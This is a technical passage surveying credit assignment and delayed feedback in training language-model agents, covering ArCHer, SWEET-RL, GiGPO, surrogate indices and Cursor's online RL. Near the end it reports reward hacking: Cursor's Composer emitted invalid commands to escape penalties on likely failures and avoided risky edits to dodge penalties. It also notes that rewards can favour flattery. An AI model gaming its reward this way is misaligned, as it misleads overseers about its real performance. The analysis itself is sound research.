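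A bad outcome also doesn't show whether the agent chose badly. Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from missing information that no action could have supplied, and from sensible attempts to find something out that turned up nothing useful. If the support assistant could have looked up the exit fee, its advice at turn 3 was a poor decision. But if the fee wasn't in any document it could reach, the same advice and rating of 0.3 would call for a different remedy.

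A few turns may decide the outcome while the rest are routine. CARL updates the model only at turns where the model was uncertain which action to take. Zhang reports that, in the paper's own tests, this matched training on every turn with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. But uncertainty is a rough guide to importance, since a model may be just as uncertain about which of two greetings to use.

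### A value function for whole turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as two nested problems. In the outer problem, each message is one action, and a value function learns to predict the outcome of the conversation. In the inner problem, each token is an action, and the reward is the value function's estimate for the finished message.

The outer level uses TD learning with two functions. One estimates the action value of a message, and the other estimates the value of the conversation so far:

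$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \text{average } Q(s,a) \text{ over messages from the current policy}$$

The arrows mean that training moves each estimate towards the expression on the right. The message's reward is its estimated advantage, Q − V. With accurate estimates, the wrong advice in the support conversation would get its reward of −0.4 as soon as the message ended. In the basic version, every token in the message gets equal credit.

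If each of the 20 messages has 64 tokens, a late rating has to be passed back over 20 steps with a message-level value function and 1,280 with a token-level one. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the worst-case error bound is γ√L times as large for the token-level function, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the bound is 7.6 times as large.

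ArCHer was tested on Twenty Questions, in which the agent has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for every question that doesn't end the game. A small language model gave the answers. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. At 200 ratings a month, PPO would take more than 40 years to reach that score and ArCHer less than five months.

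Better credit assignment explains only part of this saving. PPO discards its conversations after each round of training, while ArCHer stores them and keeps learning from them. Zhou and colleagues attribute PPO's slow progress partly to discarding these conversations and partly to noisy updates.

ArCHer's lead was smaller when the agent could learn only from a fixed set of old games. One version, which imitated old messages more strongly the higher their estimated advantage, scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for simply imitating the best games. Another version, which was trained to produce messages with high estimated value without staying close to the old ones, scored −20, the worst possible result. Value estimates for messages that never occur in the data can be far too high, and a policy trained to maximize them will choose those messages.

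### Letting the critic see the answer

A value function is easier to learn if it has more information than the agent. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called ColBench, in which an agent helps a user write a short Python program. The user's first request leaves out important details, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about them. The user is another language model that can see a reference solution. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if the program passes all ten hidden tests.

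During training, the researchers also show the reference solution to a *critic*, a model that scores the agent's messages. The agent never sees the solution. The critic can therefore score a question about rounding as useful before the user answers it. For the support company, the equivalent would be a critic that reads the customer's contract while the assistant sees only the conversation.

The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of the message scores, just as Christiano and colleagues summed step rewards. A message's score comes from the probabilities of its L tokens:

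$$A(\text{message}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid \text{history, solution})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid \text{history, solution})}$$

Here π_θ is the critic, itself a language model, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the critic from before training. A message scores well if training the critic made the message's tokens more probable. Without the division by L, the agent learned to write shorter and shorter messages, and its success rate fell to 3.6 per cent.

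To train the agent, the researchers sample 16 possible messages at each turn and rank them with the critic. They then apply *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes preferred text more probable and rejected text less probable without a separate reward model. Because the critic compares only messages for the same turn, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. The agent therefore can't gain by prolonging the conversation, as it could if its reward were a sum of turn scores that were all slightly too high.

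With an 8-billion-parameter model and 15,000 recorded conversations, the success rates were:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the hidden solution, turn-level credit did worse than whole-conversation credit, so scoring turns helped only when the critic had information that made its scores accurate. The critic also needed enough data, since DPO on whole conversations still did better with 3,000 conversations. The support company would need 15 months to collect ratings for that many.

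### Splitting the reward by progress

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) takes up RUDDER's idea of replacing a late reward with earlier ones. The agent first learns from expert demonstrations and then attempts each training task many times. A second language model reads the task up to each step and estimates that step's contribution, ĉ. This model is trained to make the contributions add up as closely as possible to the final reward.

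The model in the paper predicts each contribution directly, although Zhang describes the contribution as the change in a progress score, which would match RUDDER. The method is therefore closer to the least-squares fits of Efroni and colleagues and shares their weakness with transcripts, where giving the entire reward to the last step fits the data perfectly.

Wang and colleagues combine the contribution with a signal g, which is 1 if the environment could carry out the action and 0 if it couldn't:

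$$r_t = \alpha\,\hat c_t + \beta\,g_t$$

This teaches the agent to avoid invalid commands, but it also changes the total reward, so an agent could in principle collect more reward by taking extra valid steps that achieve nothing.

On household tasks in ALFWorld that the agent hadn't seen before, the results with a 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 73.1% |
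| GRPO | 70.9% |
| PPO | 73.9% |
| SPA-RL without progress scores | 77.6% |
| SPA-RL | 79.1% |

Most of the improvement over PPO remained when the researchers removed the progress scores and kept only the reward for valid actions. The progress scores accounted for two additional successes in 134 test tasks, which is weak evidence that the model had found the steps that mattered.

*T2SPO* (2026) estimates how far each step is from completing the task by giving an existing prediction model examples from past successes, so it doesn't need to train a separate progress model. It reports higher success than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

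### Comparing actions from the same state

GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task. Some of those attempts may pass through the same intermediate state, such as the same page of search results, and take different actions there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences to compare individual actions without running the agent again. Their method, GiGPO, adds the two comparisons together:

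$$A(\text{action}) = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega\,A^{\text{step}}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, and the second compares the discounted returns of all actions taken from the same state. The researchers set the weight ω to 1.

Suppose an agent has to buy the first product on a results page. In one attempt, it opens the second product, goes back, opens the first and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page and never finds the right product. With a reward of 1 for the purchase and γ = 0.9, the comparison at the results page is:

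| Action at the results page | Steps until purchase | Discounted return | Advantage over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open first product | 1 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open second product | 3 | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Go to next page | No purchase | 0 | −0.54 |

The method ranks the actions correctly, even though the first two came from the same successful attempt. But opening the wrong product still gets a positive advantage, which is lower than the advantage for opening the right one only because discounting penalises the detour.

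Feng and colleagues trained models of two sizes, with eight attempts per task. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Task and model size | Before training | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 4.1 | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 14.8 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 5.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 7.8 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 |

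The extra calculation adds about half a second to a six-minute training round, but the method depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65 per cent of the groups contained at least two actions from the same state. If no state recurs, the second term is zero and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. This would happen in support conversations after the first message or two, because customers write different replies.

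Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones. *BLPO* (2026) goes further by comparing similar stages of different tasks, so an agent can get credit for putting away the first of two objects even if it later drops the second. In WebShop, about 22 per cent of decisions got credit only from this comparison. The paper cautions that giving credit to more decisions doesn't show that the credit is correct, and comparing two customers at a "similar stage" could easily confuse the effect of a difficult customer with that of a bad answer.

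### Looking back over a finished task

Once a task is over, a language model can read the whole record and judge what went wrong. *AgentEvolver* (2025) has a model label each step as good or bad, turns the labels into rewards of +1 and −1, and combines them with the outcome reward. This method is simple, but Zhou and colleagues found in the ColBench experiments that such a judge was easily distracted by a message's length and format.

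A model's assessments of progress are more useful when it knows the outcome. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) asked an agent on WebShop to assess its progress before every action, and the agent's success rate fell. The same model then assessed finished attempts whose results it knew. When the agent received those assessments as examples, its success rate rose. A comparison with examples that had random progress scores suggests that the assessments themselves helped, but the paper doesn't establish that they were accurate.

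Other methods estimate what would have happened if a turn had been different. According to Zhang, HCAPO (2026) has a language model write alternative continuations for each turn, while C3 (2026) replaces a turn with a default and has a model estimate the new outcome. CCPO (2026) represents each turn as a treatment in a formal causal model. None of them normally reruns the real environment, so their scores depend on how accurately the model predicts what the environment would do.

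*RELACE* (2026) adapts the hindsight probabilities of Harutyunyan and colleagues. It treats the final state the agent reached as the goal and estimates credit from how likely the agent's actions were given that goal. The prompt for each step contains only the history up to that step and the final observation, so it omits the full later transcript, which would reveal every earlier action. The method suits tasks with a recognisable end state, such as a product page, better than a conversation that ends with "thank you" whether the advice was right or wrong.

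### Learning from preferences over whole conversations

Preferences can also train the policy directly, without a score for each turn. In the ColBench comparison, multi-turn DPO used pairs of conversations about the same task. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula with this score for each conversation:

$$\text{score} = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The sum includes only the assistant's messages. Training raises the probability of every message in the preferred conversation and lowers the probability of every message in the other, so a good question in a failed conversation becomes less likely. Zhang describes a method, iStar, that uses each turn's part of the sum after training as that turn's credit. The credit therefore reflects any errors from training, such as blame wrongly given to the goodbye.

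*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) also trains a model on comparisons of complete conversations. It drops the Bradley–Terry assumption that all preferences fit on one scale and trains the model to produce conversations that a judge prefers to those of competing policies. In the paper's tutoring experiment, language models played the student and supplied the preferences.

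*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao et al., 2024) introduces REFUEL, which has the model write two replies at the same turn and continue both conversations to the end with a simulated user. A reward model scores both conversations, and training fits the difference between the replies' log-probability ratios to the difference between the scores. In this way the model learns which reply led to the better conversation. REFUEL also trains the model on conversations it produced itself, whereas ordinary RLHF often trains only the last reply in a conversation that another model began. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model in long simulated dialogues.

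CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) also simulates the rest of the conversation to score a reply. Its reward combines success at the task with the user's effort and a language model's judgement of the interaction. A clarifying question can therefore score higher than an immediate but mistaken answer. When 201 people tried the trained model on writing tasks, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher than with the comparison model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. These people evaluated only the finished model, which had been trained on conversations with simulated users.

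Simulation can produce two conversations that have the same customer but differ from turn 3 onwards. The support company has no such pairs. If it pairs real conversations from different customers, one customer may have rated hers higher because she had an easier problem.

### Does whole-episode credit fail on long tasks?

Zhang cites two studies as evidence that it does, but neither is conclusive. In *ArCHer*, PPO improved very slowly, but it did improve. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents at first reasoned in varied ways about a task, then settled into a few fixed phrases, and eventually their performance collapsed. Zhang describes the echo trap as agents repeating the same tool calls because noisy credit can't separate useful actions from redundant ones, but the examples in *RAGEN* are of repeated reasoning.

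Late credit can't be the whole explanation, because training collapsed even on a task with a single turn. The other tasks had at most five turns. Both PPO and GRPO collapsed, although PPO's value model gives different tokens different credit. Both methods succeeded on WebShop. The models were small, with half a billion parameters in the simple games and 3 billion in WebShop.

One remedy was to train only on tasks where the agent's results varied widely between attempts. In the game Frozen Lake, PPO collapsed after about 100 training steps. Keeping the most variable 75 per cent of the data delayed the collapse to 140 steps, and keeping 50 per cent prevented it. Filtering changes which tasks the agent learns from but doesn't divide credit among the turns more finely.

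The strongest evidence that whole-episode credit can work comes from Feng and colleagues' baseline, GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 14.8 to 77.6 per cent. Comparing individual steps added another 13 points. An ALFWorld attempt can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, but that is still short compared with the software and desktop tasks in Zhang's table.

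These results suggest that, as with single responses, the main drawback of assigning credit to a whole episode is that training needs more samples. Samples are easy to collect in a simulated household but not in a customer survey.

### Who gives the judgement?

The main experiments on turn-level credit use rewards that a program can calculate. ALFWorld checks whether the agent has put the right object in the right place, WebShop compares the purchase with the request, and ColBench runs tests on the finished code. When a task involves a user, a language model plays that role. Zhou and colleagues say in *ArCHer* that they left out some dialogue and tutoring tasks because they would have needed costly user studies or measures that don't directly capture success.

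None of these experiments trains an agent on ratings that real people gave days after a conversation. A simulated user who can see the correct program behaves differently from a customer who believes wrong advice and leaves satisfied. Two customers may also rate the same conversation differently, while an automatic check returns the same result each time.

Tracing an expert's verdict back to the agent decisions that led to it can take many hours. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors reviewed the results, raised specific problems and rejected both. The research team still spent more than 100 hours analysing the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong, and found, among other things, that the agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first day.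 At that rate, tracing 200 such verdicts would take more than 10,000 hours.

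## What if the judgement comes after the model has changed?

Even a company that could trace every rating to the right turn would have to wait for the ratings. While it waits, it has hardly any ratings for its newest conversations. By the time they arrive, the company may already have replaced the model that produced those conversations.

### When silence isn't approval

Suppose 10 per cent of the assistant's conversations eventually lead to a complaint, and complaints take seven days on average. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the share of complaints that have arrived after t days is

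$$1 - e^{-t/7}$$

After three days, 35 per cent of the eventual complaints have arrived, so only 3.5 per cent of three-day-old conversations show one. If the company judged a new version of the assistant by these conversations, it would seem to have cut complaints by about two thirds even if it was no better than the old one. Counting silence as approval in training would cause the same error, because 6.7 per cent of the conversations with no complaint after three days will lead to one later.

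Online advertisers have studied this problem for years, because a purchase can follow a click by weeks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, give the delays for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and for a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo:

| Time since the click | Purchases so far, Taobao | Purchases so far, Criteo |
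|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 74% | 56% |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% |
| 7 days | 91% | 81% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

The simplest remedy is to wait until nearly all the labels have arrived, but this is impractical in advertising because new campaigns start all the time. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's model could seriously damage its performance.

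### Correcting for labels that are still to come

One correction, which Olivier Chapelle proposed at Criteo in 2014, fits two models together. The first predicts the probability p that a complaint will ever come, and the second predicts how quickly complaints come, at a rate λ. A complaint after d days and a silence that has lasted t days then have the probabilities

$$P(\text{complaint after } d) = p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}, \qquad P(\text{silence until } t) = 1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

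The first formula is a density because d can be any length of time. Silence can mean that no complaint will ever come or that one is still on its way, and the second formula adds the probabilities of these two cases. Training adjusts both models to make the record as probable as possible. In the example, the correct values of p = 0.1 and an average delay of seven days give the 3.5 per cent that the company sees after three days.

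So does a complaint rate of 20 per cent with an average delay of just under 16 days. The two explanations differ only in how fast the early complaints decline, by 13 per cent a day in the first case and 6 per cent in the second, and the company would need many complaints to distinguish them. It would do better to estimate the delays from old conversations, but that fails if the new version's mistakes take longer to surface, for instance because they concern an annual bill.

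The assumed shape of the delays can also be wrong. Ktena and colleagues found that an exponential curve described the delay of clicks on Twitter well, but it doesn't describe the delay of Criteo's purchases. A single exponential curve that matched the first 30 minutes would put practically all purchases within 12 hours, but only 56 per cent happen by then. Chapelle's model helps by letting the rate vary with the user and the advertisement, and later methods use more flexible curves.

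*Importance weighting* counts some examples more than others so that a distorted sample gives the same averages as the true population. It needs no model of the delay. At Twitter, every advertisement enters the training data at once as "not clicked", and enters again as "clicked" if a click comes later. If 1,000 conversations were recorded this way and 100 drew complaints, the data would contain 1,000 entries without a complaint and 100 with one, so the complaint rate would seem to be 9.1 per cent. Ktena and colleagues weight each positive example by 1 + p and each negative one by (1 − p)(1 + p), where p is the true probability of a positive. The 100 complaints then count as 110 and the 1,000 other entries as 990, which gives the correct 10 per cent. Since p is unknown, they use the model's current estimate and prove that training still pushes it towards the right value. Alternatively, they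 train on the distorted data and convert the resulting estimate b afterwards, using p = b/(1 − b).

In a week-long live test, with 1 per cent of the traffic for each method, both versions earned about 55 per cent more revenue per thousand requests than training without a correction. A third method, which partly reverses the earlier "not clicked" update whenever a click arrives, had done equally well on stored data but diverged within two days in the live test.

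These weights correct for the duplicate entries but not for complaints that haven't arrived. Three days after a batch of 1,000 conversations, the record holds 1,000 silences and 35 complaints, and the conversion gives 3.5 per cent. In a steady stream this doesn't matter, because late complaints about older conversations make up for the missing ones about new conversations. But when a new version launches, it has no older conversations. The problem is smaller on Twitter, where Ktena and colleagues considered nine hours long enough to tell whether a user would click.

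*Label correction* estimates which silent conversations will later bring a complaint. Chen and colleagues wait a short time, such as 30 minutes, then estimate the probability that each remaining negative label will turn positive. A conversation that has been silent for three days would count as 6.7 per cent of a complaint and 93.3 per cent of a satisfied customer. Across the 965 silent conversations in the batch, that adds 65 complaints to the 35 already known. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier weighting methods stay biased because they treat every silent conversation as a satisfied customer. This seems too harsh on the Twitter scheme, whose weights give the right rate once all the complaints are in, but Chen and colleagues report better predictions with their own method on both public and Alibaba data. Their method still has to learn from older cases which silent conversations will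 bring complaints, so its estimates would also be wrong for a new version whose complaints arrive more slowly.

According to *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, such methods mainly deal with yes-or-no labels. Satisfaction surveys are harder to handle. When 98 per cent of customers never reply, the company can estimate how many ratings are still to come, but it can learn hardly anything about the quality of the advice from the customers who don't reply.

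### How much does delay cost in theory?

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) calculates how much delay adds to regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed choice, and shows that the amount depends on whether the environment stays the same.

In a *stochastic* problem, each action's results come from a fixed distribution. An old result is then as informative as a new one, and the order in which results arrive doesn't matter. Joulani and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and store results for each action in a queue. When the algorithm wants to try an action, it gets a stored result if there is one. If there isn't, the system keeps taking that action in the real world until a result comes back. The regret is at most

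$$\text{regret without delay} \;+\; \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathrm{E}[G_i]$$

Here Δ_i is how much worse action i is than the best action, and G_i is the largest number of results for that action pending at any one time.

With 10,000 conversations a month and a two-week delay, the support company has about 4,700 conversations waiting for a rating. If the assistant gave the wrong advice in all of them, lowering each rating by 0.6 points, the total loss would be about 2,800 points. This one-time loss averages about 0.02 points per conversation over a year.

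In an *adversarial* problem, the results can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent has chosen. An old result may then say nothing about today. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learning algorithm and let each copy make its next decision only after it has seen the result of its last one. With a constant delay of τ decisions, this takes τ + 1 copies, each of which makes only a fraction of the n decisions. If one copy without delay has a regret of at most f(n), the total is at most

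$$(\tau+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right)$$

In the usual case, where f grows with the square root of n, a delay of 99 decisions makes the bound ten times as large, however long the learner runs.

The support company's problem lies somewhere between the two. Most customers want the same things this month as last month, but tariffs and products change. Joulani and colleagues also assume that the delay may depend on the action but not on how well it turned out. That is unrealistic here, because unhappy customers often complain only once a bill arrives, while satisfied customers may answer a survey the same day. The first ratings to arrive are then too favourable. These results are also only upper bounds, and matching lower bounds existed only for problems in which the learner eventually sees what every action would have earned.

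Delay has a similar effect when each decision is a whole episode. In Kuang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the agent plays each episode normally, but the record of its states, actions and rewards becomes available only some episodes later. The agent keeps track of which value functions are still plausible and picks one at random for each new episode, so it goes on trying different policies while it waits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

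$$\sqrt{d^3 H^3 T} \;+\; d^2 H^2\, \mathrm{E}[\tau]$$

where H is the number of steps per episode, T is the total number of steps, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and E[τ] is the average delay in episodes. As in the simpler stochastic problem, the delay term doesn't grow with time. It can still be large, since ten features and 20 steps multiply the average delay by 40,000.

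Kuang and colleagues cite an earlier bound for rewards that can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The bound contains the square root of the sum of all the delays, a term that keeps growing with the number of episodes when the delay is constant.

These results are at most a rough guide for language models. They assume that rewards and state changes are linear in a known list of features, and nobody has such a list for conversations. Before each episode, the algorithms also re-estimate everything from all the data, whereas a company trains its language model in small steps, each starting from the previous one.

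### Learning from an older model's outputs

A late rating also belongs to an output that the present model might never produce. Importance weights can correct for this too. Each old action counts in proportion to how much more likely it is now than it was then:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

In the support example, retraining cut the wrong advice from one time in three to one time in six. Old conversations with the wrong advice get a weight of 0.5, and those with the correct advice get 1.25. The average of the old ratings, 0.7, then becomes

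$$\tfrac13 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \;+\; \tfrac23 \times 1.25 \times 0.9 = 0.8$$

which is the correct average for the new assistant.

Reweighting old ratings becomes less precise when the assistant has changed at many turns, because the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If all 20 turns had changed by as much as turn 3, the weights would range from about one millionth to 87, and a few conversations would dominate the average. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted ratings that would give an equally precise average. In this case, 200 old ratings would give an average about as precise as 19 new ones.

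In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained language models on old outputs. A few outputs with very large weights dominated the updates, and a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicted the rise in variance. Their method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low. It kept training stable on data up to 128 updates old.

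PPO and GRPO limit the damage more crudely, by *clipping*. Once a token's weight leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm gives the model no incentive to move it further in that direction. With old data, this discards much of what the model could learn. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) widened the range to between 0 and 5, and the model again learned quickly at first, so the old outputs must have contained useful information. The model later collapsed because of a narrow group of updates that lowered the probability of tokens it had already made much rarer.

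A reward model can reuse old ratings more safely. It learns how people rate transcripts, and a transcript's rating doesn't depend on which version of the assistant wrote it. A March conversation in which the assistant promised free cancellation still counts as bad in June. The company can therefore train the reward model on old ratings and use it to score new responses from the current assistant immediately. The policy update doesn't need importance weights because it uses only these new responses.

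This works only while the new outputs resemble the old ones. If the assistant starts to answer cancellation questions with a link to a calculator, the reward model has to predict how customers would rate that without ratings of similar answers. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which kept up the same rally endlessly. Old ratings also mislead if the standard behind them changes. If the company abolished its exit fee, "you can cancel for free" would become the right answer, but the old ratings would still count against it.

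### How old can the data be?

Developers often train on slightly old outputs on purpose, because long responses take time to generate and waiting for the slowest one would leave the training hardware idle. In *asynchronous* training, some machines generate responses with a recent copy of the model while others update the model.

In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues found that RLHF generally performed worse as its training data got older. An online version of direct preference optimisation was the most robust to old data, and larger models were more robust than small ones. With a modest lag in the data, they trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40 per cent faster than with the ordinary method and reached the same final quality.

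Later experiments mostly use mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. They agree that a lag of a few updates does little harm. *DORA* (2026) caps the lag at three updates. It found that responses from a model one update old were as good as fresh ones to problems of the same difficulty. That is unsurprising, because the model improved by only about 0.1 per cent per update. With longer lags, the choice of algorithm matters more:

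- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16, and average accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested.
- In *GAC* (2026), other methods for old data fell 4 to 5 points behind ordinary training at a lag of 16 updates. The paper's own correction scored 53.7 per cent, compared with 53.8 for ordinary training. At a lag of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed entirely.

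The number of updates is only half the story, because a model that takes small steps changes less in the same number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the step size, or learning rate, and the number of updates between fresh copies of the model. The table gives the number of updates before performance collapsed, which was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters:

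| Updates between fresh copies | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | No collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

When the interval doubled from 8 to 16 updates, the largest safe learning rate in the table halved. At 32, every rate in the table led to collapse, but in a separate run at 8 × 10⁻⁸ the larger model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the time. Some of these runs improved for a while first, so a company that tested a new schedule only briefly could easily mistake a run that would later collapse for a stable one. Most of these results come from one run per setting, although three repeats with the larger model and the longest interval gave the same collapse times.

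How stale ratings become over a two-week delay depends on how many times the company updates the assistant. If it makes no updates, the ratings aren't stale at all. If it makes 1,000, the pattern in the table would require a learning rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹, about a fiftieth of the smallest one there. That is far outside the range that Song and colleagues tested, but it suggests that updating a policy directly on ratings that old would be either unstable or extremely slow.

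### Early signals in place of late ones

Companies that test changes to their products often can't wait for the final outcome either. Many use a *surrogate index*, which predicts it from early signals. The support company could look at old conversations and find that customers who contact it again within a day go on to give an average rating of 0.4, while the rest give 0.8. It could then try a clearer style of explanation on a random half of its customers. If repeat contacts fall from 20 to 10 per cent, the predicted average rating rises from 0.72 to 0.76, and the company knows this after one day instead of two weeks.

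*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what has to be true for this to work. The company has to assign the change at random, or at least in a way that is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. The link between early signals and late ratings has to be the same in the old data and the new. And the early signals have to capture the whole effect, so that once they are known, the change itself says nothing more about the rating:

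$$\text{rating} \;\perp\; \text{change} \;\mid\; \text{early signals, customer's characteristics}$$

The wrong advice at turn 3 breaks this last condition. It pleases customers, so fewer of them get in touch the next day. If repeat contacts fell to 5 per cent, the index would predict a rating of 0.78, but the true average is 0.3. The harm comes entirely through the bill, which no signal from the first day reflects. Adding signals helps only if one of them captures this harm, for example by checking whether the customer's contract has an exit fee.

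Hidden causes can bias the index even when the signals capture the whole effect. Patient customers, for example, may be both less likely to call back and more generous with ratings. The index would then overstate how much a fall in repeat contacts raises ratings, and so exaggerate the benefit of the change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers the number of customers who stay.

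The method has done well in some settings. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared surrogate predictions with revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the real one. Choosing whom to target by maximising only the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which draws on experiments at Netflix, concludes that the extra tests a company can run are probably worth more than the reliability it gives up. Many companies are less careful, and according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), some simply multiply the short-term effect on a metric by a fixed factor.

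A learning agent can use predictions in the same way. Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, simulated a hotel that sets prices daily and learns up to 14 days later which guests cancel or change their bookings. Their agent predicts the late part of each reward and learns at once, while a comparison agent waits for the real figure. The two did equally well under stable conditions. When demand or competition shifted in ways the prediction model could represent, the predicting agent did significantly better in five of ten cases, by up to 12.4 per cent. When guests behaved in ways the model couldn't represent, it earned 1.4 to 2.6 per cent less. More data would not remove that loss, because the prediction model stayed fixed. Shen and Jaillet prove that an error of ε in the model can shift the learned action values in proportion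 to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

The next step is to combine early and late signals. Algorithms for bandit problems, in which one decision doesn't affect the next, can use the first day's signals as a rough estimate of the outcome, act on that estimate, and correct it when the real rating arrives. The wrong advice would then be overrated for two weeks instead of indefinitely, but only if the company keeps collecting late ratings. About 4,700 more customers may still hear the same advice before the correction.

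### Tools that learn from their users

Some developers avoid long delays by choosing a signal that arrives quickly and retraining several times a day. The best-documented examples come from the code editor Cursor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a key press. In Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company explains how it trains the model on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

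$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25 per cent.

Jain points out that the policy gradient needs outputs from the current model, which the company can get only by giving each new version to users. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same, if use of the editor did too, but programmers had to dismiss far fewer bad ones.

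*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent for longer pieces of work, on signals such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. These signals usually arrive within an hour, and a full cycle of collecting data, training and testing takes about five hours. In a randomised comparison, edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Jackson and colleagues say that the short cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy, and that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

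Composer also learned to exploit missing feedback. The team had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so these received neither reward nor penalty. Composer began to produce invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. The team stopped this by counting those attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

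A quick signal can be the wrong one. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot tool for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. In *The road to better completions*, the company says it realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code, which takes longer to find out, and a newer model scores 20 per cent higher on that measure. A thumbs-up in a chat arrives just as quickly as an acceptance, but it can reward flattery as easily as good advice.

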